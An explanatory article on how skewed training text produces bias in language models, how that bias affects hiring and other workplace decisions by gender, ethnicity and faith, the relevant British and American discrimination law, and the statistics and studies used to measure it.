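# Training-data bias in language models and its effects on workers by gender, ethnicity and faith

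## What language models are, and what counts as bias against a worker

Training-data bias is bias in a language model's behaviour that comes from skewed or stereotyped content in the text its developers used to train it. A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and that its developer then adapts to follow instructions. People wrote much of that text, so the model learns their assumptions about who does which job, and who does it well, along with grammar and facts. Employers now use language models to sort applications and draft appraisals, and workers use them for advice and for the work itself, so a learned assumption can keep somebody from getting an interview or a pay rise. How often this happens depends on the model and the task. Test results also changed sharply between the models of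 2023 and those of 2026, so a finding means little without the model's name and date.

### How developers make a language model

Developers build a model in stages, and bias can enter or change at each one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer collects a general corpus of web pages, books, code and other documents, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it.

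A training document might begin "The engineer opened her laptop". After "The engineer opened", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, say 30% for "his" and 10% for "her". The document has "her", so the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "her" slightly more probable at that point. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is 2.3 at 10% and would have been 1.2 at 30%. Pretraining lowers the average error over the whole corpus. Learning a rule of grammar, a fact of geography or a prejudice about engineers lowers this average in the same way, if it helps the model predict what people wrote.

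This training produces a base model, which continues text and doesn't necessarily do what a user wants. If it receives an exam question, it may well produce another exam question, because one question follows another in an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it further on example answers. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and more training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Post-training shapes the model's tone, how readily it follows instructions and which requests it refuses. Developers also use it to discourage openly prejudiced answers.

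Some organisations fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A recruitment firm that fine-tuned a model on ten years of its own shortlists would pass on to the model any preferences its recruiters had in that period. Developers design and train a purpose-built model for one task, field or community from the start.

An employer can use a language model to screen applicants without training one. The employer, or its software supplier, sends a general model a prompt containing the job description, the applicant's CV and an instruction to return a score from 1 to 10. Ordinary software then advances every applicant who scores above a cut-off. The CV usually contains identity cues, meaning details that suggest which group a person belongs to, such as a name, a pronoun, membership of a mosque's football club or a degree taught in Welsh. The prompt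 can therefore indicate an applicant's sex or religion even if it states neither.

### Where workers meet one

Hiring is the best-known of several cases. *AI Inequalities at Work* (Dencik, Brand and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on workplace AI for TUC Cymru, the trade union body for Wales, covers recruitment, the direction, evaluation and disciplining of staff, and the newer use of generative AI. It reports that AI in British recruitment is most widespread in entry-level hiring at large organisations, where young people make up a disproportionate share of applicants. The review includes older scoring and monitoring software as well as language models, so it is a better guide to workplace AI in general than to any particular model. It found that the technology has so far tended to extend or introduce inequality, but it also describes tools that brought disabled workers into processes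 that had excluded them.

Language models can play a part in many ordinary moments of a person's working life. A recruiter asks one to rank CVs. A human resources department asks what salary to offer a new analyst, and the analyst asks a chatbot what salary to request. A manager enters some notes and gets back a reference or an annual appraisal, with wording generated by the model. A student asks which careers would suit them. Many professionals also write to a model throughout the working day, in their own dialect or their second language, and depend on the quality of its responses.

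These cases differ in who makes the decision. When a model ranks CVs, an employer acts on the ranking. When a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request and it suggests less than it would to a man with the same record, she loses money even though no employer has treated her differently. The UK government's *AI Insights*, guidance on bias in language models updated in March 2026, warns that a biased model can affect millions of people, far more than one prejudiced recruiter could, and that its users may scrutinise it less because software looks impartial.

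### Protected characteristics and two kinds of discrimination

The law forbids only some kinds of unfair treatment at work, including discrimination based on certain traits, called protected characteristics. In Britain, the *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, religion or belief, age, disability, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, so ethnicity falls under it. Religion includes having no religion, and belief includes philosophical belief. The Act requires a minister to add caste to the definition of race by order, but the definition still does not include it, even though a reader or a model can infer caste from some South Asian surnames.

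Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on discrimination at work, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal laws cover age and disability. Title VII applies to employers with fifteen or more employees. It defines religion to include observance and practice as well as belief, unless the employer shows that accommodating a practice would cause undue hardship. Wearing a headscarf or being unavailable on Saturdays can therefore count as religion, which matters for software that reads photographs or availability forms.

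Britain and the United States both recognise two main forms of discrimination. The British Act defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic". An employer discriminates directly if it rejects Fatima but interviews Emily on the same CV because of what the name Fatima suggests. American lawyers call this disparate treatment. Ogletree Deakins, an American employment law firm, describes it as intentional and adds that plaintiffs can prove it with indirect evidence, including data. The British definition does not require intent, which matters when a program made the decision. British employers can defend direct discrimination as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim only where the characteristic is age, and under Title VII business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination.

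Indirect discrimination involves a rule that applies to everybody. Suppose an employer rejects every applicant with a career break of more than a year. Under the *Equality Act*, a woman excluded by the rule has a claim if the employer also applies it to men, if it puts both women as a group and her personally at a particular disadvantage, and if the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The career break is a proxy, a detail that is not itself a protected characteristic but is correlated with one.

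The American counterpart is disparate impact, under Title VII. The worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on one of the listed grounds. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative practice. If the worker cannot separate the elements of a decision process, a provision added in 1991 allows the whole process to be analysed as one practice. This provision seems to fit a model that turns a CV into a single number. Title VII also prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or setting different cut-offs, by race or sex, which rules out one obvious way to correct a disparity.

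British law does not fully protect workers from discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, such as the gender and ethnicity that a CV can reveal. A section of the *Equality Act* on combined discrimination would cover, for example, someone whom an employer treats worse for being a Black woman, in a way that neither Black men nor white women experience. Parliament passed the section in 2010, but no government has brought it into force.

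### Four things that go by the name of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" more loosely than lawyers use "discrimination". *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. Of the 189 papers, 151 dealt with gender, 57 with race or ethnicity and 36 with religion. The evidence on faith is therefore thinner, and the small number of findings does not show that the problem is minor.

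"Bias" can refer to at least four different things. The first is skewed text, where a corpus mentions some groups rarely or mostly in certain roles. The second is a learned stereotype, an association inside the model between a group and a trait or occupation. The third is unequal treatment, where a model gives different results to people who are identical apart from their group. The fourth is unequal outcomes, where one group as a whole fares worse than another. Each of the first three can produce the next, but doesn't always.

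Skewed text does not necessarily teach a model a stereotype. For example, a corpus of billions of pages might include a few thousand pages of newsletters from a small trade, nearly all of them about men. Although this text is badly skewed, the model may have been trained on too little of it to associate the trade with men.

A learned stereotype does not always lead to unequal treatment. A model may write "she" every time it is asked for a story about a nurse, yet give John and Joan the same score when they apply for a nursing post with the same CV, because the prompt directs it to qualifications and the qualifications match. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) found similar differences between tasks when they tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in nine areas of use, scoring fairness from 0 to 1, with 1 the fairest. Meta's LLaMA 8B had the best score of the eight, 0.78,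 on a test of whether the tone of a model's free writing changes with the gender of its subject. It scored 0.47 on recruitment, behind five other models, when the researchers changed only the gender or ethnicity on a CV and compared acceptance rates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.37 on free writing and 0.67 on recruitment. The recruitment score rests on a single dataset, so the exact ranking deserves little weight, but the model with the best writing score would still have been a poor choice for screening applicants.

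Unequal treatment does not always produce unequal outcomes. A model might score men higher for engineering jobs and women higher for care jobs, even when their CVs are identical. If the two effects are the same size and the employer hires equally for both kinds of job, men and women pass at the same overall rate, although some women still lose engineering jobs and some men lose care jobs because of their sex.

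Outcomes can also be unequal without unequal treatment, as with the rule on career breaks. A model that applies this rule gives the same score to a man and a woman with identical CVs, but it rejects more women because more women have taken breaks.

The legal categories apply to the last two senses. Unequal treatment of identical people is close to direct discrimination, and unequal outcomes are the starting point for a claim of indirect discrimination. Neither statute forbids a skewed corpus or a learned stereotype as such, because both statutes concern what employers and other bodies do to people. *AI Insights*, which is government guidance, makes a similar technical distinction between intrinsic bias, which training encodes in a model's internal representations, and extrinsic bias, which appears when the model performs differently across groups in use.

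The distinction also limits what any one test can prove. If a model accepts a CV under the name James and rejects the same CV under the name Jamal, that is unequal treatment, whatever caused it. The result alone does not establish training-data bias, because the cause might instead be post-training or the wording of the employer's prompt.

### Harm to a group's image and harm to its members

Ghosh and Wilson argue that a bias is only a leaning, which no dataset can be free of, and that harm begins when the leaning has bad consequences for someone. They follow a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew in 2017 between representational and allocative harm. Representational harm lies in how a group is portrayed, for instance when a model makes every surgeon a man or leaves some groups out. Allocative harm affects what the group's members receive, such as a job, a loan or a place on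 a training course.

Bias in allocation is usually more urgent for a worker than bias in portrayal. In their overall score, Mekky and colleagues count recruitment three times as much as news summaries or general chat, because a lost job is harder to undo than a slanted paragraph. They concede that the weights are a matter of judgement. One difficulty is that bias in portrayal can lead to bias in allocation. If a model drafts references that praise a woman's warmth and a man's analytical skill, the difference in portrayal can affect who is promoted once a panel reads the two side by side.

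### Measuring the difference

Most of the evidence on hiring comes from correspondence audits, a method older than language models. Researchers submit applications that differ only in identity cues and compare the decisions, so the method isolates unequal treatment well.

The callback gap is the percentage-point difference between two groups in how often their applications advance. If 30% of men's applications advance and 25% of women's do, the gap is 5 points.

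The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the same example it is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. Its best-known use is the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) published in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher one that way. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, though people often quote the rule as a pass mark. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If three of five men and two of five women are selected, for example, the ratio is 0.67, but the groups are too small for it to be much evidence of adverse impact.

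The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not religion, so an employer could follow them fully without ever comparing Muslim applicants with Christian ones. Also, if the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine its separate steps. A model's initial screening could therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold unnoticed if later interviews offset the disparity.

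The rule's official standing is now in doubt. As recently as 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the rest of the US government on law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department said that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The EEOC plans to withdraw them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that a final rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Disparate impact remains in the statute, and private plaintiffs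 and state agencies can still rely on it. The ratio also remains usable as a yardstick, because it is only arithmetic.

Neither the gap nor the ratio shows whether a difference could be luck. For matched pairs the usual check is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It sets aside every pair in which both versions got the same decision and looks only at the split pairs. If the identity cue made no difference, a split pair would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a fair coin. Call the number of pairs in which only the man's version passed *b*, and the number in which only the woman's passed *c*. The statistic, with the customary small correction for working in whole numbers, is

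(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than about one time in twenty, and by convention researchers call such a result statistically significant.

An invented example shows how the measures behave. A researcher gives a model 1,000 pairs of identical CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Both versions pass in 200 pairs, only the man's in 60, only the woman's in 40, and neither in 700. The man's version has passed 260 times and the woman's 240, so the rates are 26% and 24%. The callback gap is 2 points. The impact ratio is 24 ÷ 26, or 0.92, comfortably above four-fifths. McNemar's statistic is 19² ÷ 100, or 3.61, just short of significance. (Without the correction it would be 4.0, just over the line, which says something about how much to make of the line.)

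Suppose the researcher now runs 10,000 pairs and gets the same proportions. The table also includes a third case, in which a stricter screen rejects both versions in the 200 pairs where both had passed and leaves the other results unchanged.

| | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 1,000 pairs, stricter screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 200 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Only the man's passes | 60 | 600 | 60 |
| Only the woman's passes | 40 | 400 | 40 |
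| Neither passes | 700 | 7,000 | 900 |
| Pass rates (man, woman) | 26%, 24% | 26%, 24% | 6%, 4% |
| Callback gap | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| McNemar's statistic | 3.61 | 39.6 | 3.61 |

With ten times the pairs, the gap and the ratio are unchanged, because they measure the size of the difference. McNemar's statistic measures the strength of the evidence that any difference exists, and it has risen to 39.6, a value that chance would produce less than once in a billion trials. The model is no more biased than before, but the researcher can be much surer of the bias. So "no significant difference" in a small audit may mean only that the audit was small, and "highly significant" in a huge one may describe a gap of a fraction of a percentage point. The larger audit also shows that a model can pass the four-fifths rule while treating men and women differently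 beyond reasonable doubt.

Under the stricter screen, the same 60 men and 40 women gained from their names and the gap is still 2 points, but the ratio has dropped from a clear pass to a clear failure because so few people now get through. An impact ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the selection rates behind it. For a popular job where a model advances one applicant in twenty, a gap that looks trivial in percentage points can mean that one group's chances are a third lower than the other's.

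None of the three measures shows how often changing the name changes the decision, which matters to the individual applicant. Some researchers therefore also report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only the identity cue does. In the original 1,000 pairs, 100 decisions changed, a flip rate of 10%. That is five times the callback gap, because most of the changes cancelled out. If 50 changes had favoured each group, the gap would have been zero, the ratio would have been 1, and McNemar's test would have shown no significant difference, even though 100 decisions still changed. Some of the changes are probably noise, since a language model can score the same CV differently on two runs. A careful audit measures this noise by submitting identical copies.

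## How skewed text becomes a biased model

In pretraining, a model can learn only the associations its corpus contains. Those associations depend on who wrote the text, what the developer filtered out, and how often words for a group appear near words for a job or trait. Commercial developers publish little about their corpora, so most of the evidence comes from open models released with their training text.

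### Who writes the text

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of a ChatGPT model's training text women wrote. In *Who Authors the Internet?*, Kuntz and Silva (2023) estimate that women wrote 26.5% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They took OpenAI's published list of sources, guessed what share of each source's authors were women, and weighted the guesses by how much each source contributed to training.

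| Source | Share of training text | Women's estimated share | What the estimate uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a copy of much of the web | 60% | 19% | Average for patents (13%), Wikipedia (9%) and news sites (37%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | 31% | Women's share of Reddit users |
| Two collections of books | 16% | 50% | Women's share of recent authors |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Women's share of Wikipedia editors |

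Each guess relies on a proxy for the people who wrote the text. Reddit users mostly didn't write the pages they link to, the Wikipedia survey dates from 2010, and OpenAI has not said which books it used. The web row affects the total most. If women wrote 40% of the crawled pages, the total would be about 39%. The direction of the estimate seems more reliable than the exact figure. Kuntz and Silva treat the amount of guesswork as their main finding.

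Men wrote a larger share of older books. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) inferred authors' gender from names in the Japanese national library's records, and estimated that men made up 92% of authors in 1944 and about two-thirds in 1998. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) examined English-language books by decade. Most of these books are also in Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 books that developers have used to train language models. White and Christian authors predominated in every period, and men outnumbered women, though by less in recent decades. A model trained on such books may get much of its material on Islam or Hinduism from writers outside those faiths.

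Authorship matters partly because writers choose subjects as well as words. Kuntz and Silva cite a study of blogs in which men of all ages wrote more than women about politics, technology and money. When fewer of a corpus's writers are women, more of its material on women at work comes from men.

### What the filters remove

Before training a model, developers filter web text to remove duplicates, spam and pages that a program scores as low in quality. Some filters are lists of banned words. Others are classifiers, programs that learn to separate good text from bad using approved examples, often from Wikipedia. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), several prominent datasets now depend on such classifiers, and rewriting a passage in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it through. In many cases, the classifier learned from quality ratings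 produced by another language model, so those ratings affect which text later models are trained on.

Style varies with schooling, region and class, so filtering text by style removes more of some groups' writing than others'. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on articles from high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large, urban and in a wealthy area. It also gave high ratings to many factually unreliable news articles, which suggests that it measured formality more than accuracy.

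The developers of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every page containing a word from a banned list. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of data filtering, summarises earlier work that found this filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned marginalised groups. Such a filter removes a support group's website as well as pornography if both use the same banned word.

The most detailed evidence concerns African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open corpora for it. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text that a classifier rates as educational. The researchers also tested 16 automatic filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove text in African American Language than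 text in the mainstream English associated with white Americans.

The text that remains often represents the dialect poorly. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read samples from C4. They judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and thought that a machine had produced most of those. Some of the others came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents that the search identified overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are authentic but not typical of how a Black accountant writes to a client.

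The percentages are approximate. The software that identified the dialect was trained on Twitter posts, and the readers found no features of the dialect in more than half of the documents they checked. They also disagreed almost completely about which texts were stereotyped, so the finding that about a quarter of them were stereotyped deserves little weight. But even if the percentages were a hundred times too low, the dialect would still be scarce in most of these corpora.

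### From word counts to associations

The next step is how often words appear near each other. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted male and female terms near the names of 220 occupations in Dolma, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's first OLMo models. Female terms were more common than male terms for only 28 occupations. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

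Raw counts can mislead, because a common word turns up near everything. Researchers therefore use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks applied to word association in 1990. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and each additional point doubles their frequency relative to chance.

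In an invented corpus of a million sentences, "nurse" appears in 1,000, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. By chance alone, a tenth of the "nurse" sentences (100) would contain "she" and a fifth (200) would contain "he". If the actual counts are 400 and 100, the scores are log₂(400 ÷ 100), or +2, for "she" and log₂(100 ÷ 200), or −1, for "he". The 3-point gap means that, relative to chance, "nurse" goes with "she" eight times as strongly as with "he", although the raw counts differ only fourfold.

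PMI doesn't take meaning into account, so "She thanked the nurse" counts towards the link between "she" and "nurse" even if the nurse is a man. The score is also unreliable for rare words. If a small faith appears in only 20 sentences, appearing twice with another word by chance can produce a strong association.

A model that predicts text well has to learn these frequencies. Suppose that in some corpus the words "The nurse said that" come before "she" 80% of the time and before "he" 20% of the time. By the error measure from pretraining, −log *p*, a model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an average error of 0.69. A model that gives 80% and 20% has an average error of 0.50, and one that overshoots to 95% and 5% has an average error of 0.64. The average error is always lowest at the true frequencies, so a model cannot predict this corpus as well as possible and also treat the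 two pronouns as equally likely. Context can override the general pattern. After "My brother is a nurse, and", a good model gives "he" a higher probability than "she".

Researchers had found learned stereotypes in simpler programs before 2020. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, computed from the words around it, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan reported in *Science* that embeddings of ordinary web text reproduced biases that psychologists had measured in people, such as linking women's names more closely with family than with careers. These results do not apply directly to language models, which compute a new representation of each word from the whole context instead of giving it one fixed list.

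### Watching bias appear during training

If stereotypes come from word frequencies, they should appear as a model learns to predict text and be strongest where its training corpus is most skewed. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The main models were Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, and OLMo 2, whose technical report dates from 2025. The largest had 13 billion parameters.

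The researchers used two sets of sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Each item has a stereotyped version and a version that reverses the stereotype, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two versions, adjusting for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped version was more probable, so 50% means no overall lean. The table gives CrowS-Pairs scores for the OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters.

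| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Before training | 0.5% of pretraining | 7% of pretraining | End of pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 320 | 57% | 60% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| Race or colour | 508 | 53% | 56% | 58% | 59% | 56% |
| Nationality | 216 | 38% | 46% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| Religion | 111 | 21% | 34% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Social class or occupation | 190 | 47% | 68% | 63% | 71% | 71% |
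| All ten categories | 1,677 | 46% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 60% |

Nearly two-thirds of the score's overall rise during pretraining came in the first 0.5% of that stage. The score then rose slowly, and post-training left it unchanged overall, though the scores for some individual categories shifted.

An untrained model has learned nothing about any faith, so its score of 21% in the religion row presumably comes from the wording of the pairs, for instance from how the names of religions split into tokens. The rise of more than 20 points is therefore more informative than the final 44%, which on its own would make the model seem to lean against religious stereotypes.

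Across this model's checkpoints, the bias score rose with the model's general ability to predict text. The correlation on CrowS-Pairs was 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the stretch of training. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that climb early and then level off will correlate strongly.

The comparison with the corpora is more informative. For a pair such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", the researchers calculated the PMI of "Italy" with "lazy" and subtracted its PMI with "diligent". They counted words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's pretraining text. They then tested whether the model leaned further towards the stereotype on pairs with more skewed counts, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. There was no such relationship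 before training. From step 2,000 onwards, it was positive and statistically significant on both sets of sentences, for both OLMo 2 and Pythia. It also held within most individual categories of stereotype.

Yahia and colleagues also compared ten versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in the random numbers that set their starting state and the order of their data. The versions' overall scores were within 4 points of each other, but their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance, a category with only 72 pairs, differed by up to 19 points. A single model's score in a small category may therefore be largely luck.

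Changing the corpus also had mixed effects. The researchers compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentences, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. A developer could not have predicted these results from how prejudiced a source seemed.

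Finally, the researchers added noise to several models' internal representation of the group word, which weakened the stereotyped preference. Restoring the original values at particular points brought it back. Values copied from a base model restored the preference in its post-trained version about as well as that version's own values, which suggests that post-training left the association largely intact.

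The paper's tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and none of them had a model score a CV. This evidence is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that effective debiasing has to take place during pretraining.

### Changing the text and retraining

A model's gender bias about jobs can match the pronoun counts in its training text even if the pronouns didn't cause the bias. Documents about nurses differ from documents about engineers in many other ways, such as the first names, hobbies and family circumstances they mention, and a model might learn to associate each job with a gender from those. To test whether the pronouns cause the bias, researchers have to change them and leave everything else the same.

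*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, October 2025) did this with two OLMo 2 models, of one billion and seven billion parameters. It used WinoBias, a test made of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. Replacing "she" with "he" does not change the right answer, but a biased model does better when the pronoun fits the job's stereotype.

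The researchers selected the sentence pairs that a model answered correctly with the stereotyped pronoun and wrongly with the other. They went back to a slightly earlier checkpoint and found every document in the next stretch of pretraining text that mentioned a profession from those pairs. They swapped the pronouns in these documents, changing "he" to "she" for mostly male jobs and the reverse for mostly female ones. Then they retrained the model from that checkpoint on the whole stretch, with the documents in the same order, and repeated the run with the original text for comparison.

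The edit affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents, depending on the model and the direction of the swap, but at most 0.7% of the tokens. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences narrowed in both models, for male and for female jobs. The smaller model was more biased before the edit and improved more.

The pronoun experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than the correlations in the checkpoint study, where Yahia and colleagues could adjust only for the differences they had thought of, word frequency and sentence length. In the pronoun experiment, the altered and unaltered runs differed only in their pronouns, so a consistent difference between the resulting models has to come from the pronouns. Nadkarni and colleagues noticed that even two runs on identical text gave slightly different models, because of how the work is divided among processors, so they ran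 each condition three times.

The experiment is also much narrower. It covered 500 training steps of the smaller model, about 0.03% of its full pretraining, and 150 of the larger, all early in training. It used between 18 and 91 selected sentence pairs. It shows that pronouns near the name of a job can cause a model's gender bias, but not how much of a finished model's bias they explain or whether retraining on edited text is a practical remedy. Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause. When they removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, the models learned fewer of these facts but still learned many, so counting words within documents seems to miss part of what models learn from.

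### The argument that a model only mirrors society

People often defend biased output by arguing that the model only reflects the world. They say that because most engineers are men, a model that predicts an engineer is a man has learned something true.

Kuntz and Silva write that "LLMs mirror the inputs they are fed", and those inputs do not represent the workforce accurately. Thaler and colleagues compared the Dolma training corpus with real-world employment statistics and found women under-represented in most occupations. Who wrote the text and how it was filtered explain some of this, and the text's age may too, since a novel from 1955 describes the workplaces of its time. Writers also tend to mention what surprises them. They seldom write "yellow banana", because bananas are usually yellow, and *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) takes its title from the possibility that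 they likewise mention workers' gender when it is unusual for the job. This habit could make female carpenters seem more common in text than they are, so text may over-represent women in some occupations.

But suppose a corpus exactly matched the real share of women in every job. Would a model be biased if it used that share to judge an applicant?

A model can learn an accurate figure about a group and still judge its members unfairly, partly because a group's share of a profession doesn't measure its members' ability. Suppose that a country has 1,000 engineers, of whom 150 are women, and that 120 of the women and 680 of the men are excellent. A model that learned that women make up 15% of engineers would be right, but 80% of each group is excellent. The 15% has no bearing on whether a particular woman with an engineering degree and ten years' experience can do the job, so a model that marks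 her down because few engineers are women is wrongly treating rarity as a sign of lower ability.

Using group averages is easier to defend where groups really do differ in something relevant to the job. If fewer of the women in a pool of applicants have run a large project, for example, an employer could argue that ignoring the difference throws away accurate information. But an applicant's CV normally shows whether she has run a large project, and once the model has processed it, the average for her sex adds little or nothing. If the CV doesn't show this, the average might slightly improve the guess, but the employer would be holding one woman responsible for what other women have not done. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It is unequal treatment, and British law counts it as direct discrimination even if the average is accurate.

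The same number is harmless in other uses. A manufacturer deciding how many safety boots to make in women's sizes should use the real share of women in the trade. The learned frequency can therefore be accurate even when a decision based on it is biased. Using the current share to choose new staff would also preserve whatever past exclusion helped produce it.

### Copying skew and amplifying it

A model makes larger errors when it exaggerates the frequencies in its text than when it matches them, as the nurse example showed. Pretraining reduces these errors, so on average the model's probabilities should end up close to the skew in the corpus.

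A model's output can be more skewed than its training text because of how software picks words from the model's probabilities. If a model writing about a nurse gives "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 20%, software that always picks the likelier word will call every nurse "she". Many systems instead pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, but a setting called temperature can make the likelier words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises "she" from 80% to 94%.

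A cut-off score in hiring can have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives a man's CV 7.1 out of 10 and an identical CV from a woman 6.9. The difference is trivial, but with a cut-off of 7, only the man gets an interview.

Language models do amplify bias in practice, though not uniformly. For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) had ChatGPT write short stories about people in given occupations. In jobs that people associate with women, almost all the characters were women, a far higher share than human bias would predict. In jobs that people associate with men, the stories reinforced the stereotype for some, especially manual trades, but most of the doctors were women. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) reported on a study in nine languages which found that image generators also magnify gender stereotypes.

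Language models can write stories full of female doctors even though men predominate in their pretraining text. Later training may be part of the reason. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, counted gendered words in Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a set of example answers for post-training, and found more female words than male ones.

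## What later training changes, and why different models share a bias

Employers rarely use a base model rather than a post-trained one, and post-training data can be skewed differently from web text, as the surplus of female words in Dolci-Instruct-SFT suggests. In the checkpoint study, post-training left a small model's overall stereotype score unchanged, but none of the tests involved hiring. Comparisons of hiring decisions before and after post-training have found clearer changes, some of which disadvantage applicants.

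### How example answers and ratings act on a bias

Training on example answers makes a model more likely to produce text like the examples. If many of the examples feature male nurses, the link between "nurse" and "she" weakens. If the examples only teach the model to decline openly sexist questions, it may still score a woman's CV lower, so the bias is hidden. Many examples about respecting a disadvantaged group might even lead the model to favour that group's members, reversing the bias.

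Later training seems to change a model's internal associations less than its outward behavior. Yahia and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three small models. The preference for stereotyped sentences about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three. On average, gender stereotypes remained the strongest, followed by professional and then racial ones.

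Training on preferences is less direct. Developers use the raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

so an answer with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of winning. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, and further training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

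Reward models' scores can depend on identity as well as quality. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting statements such as "I am a woman." in front of otherwise identical answers shifted reward models' preferences. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork, a public reward model, scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person than when it mentioned a woman or a Black person.

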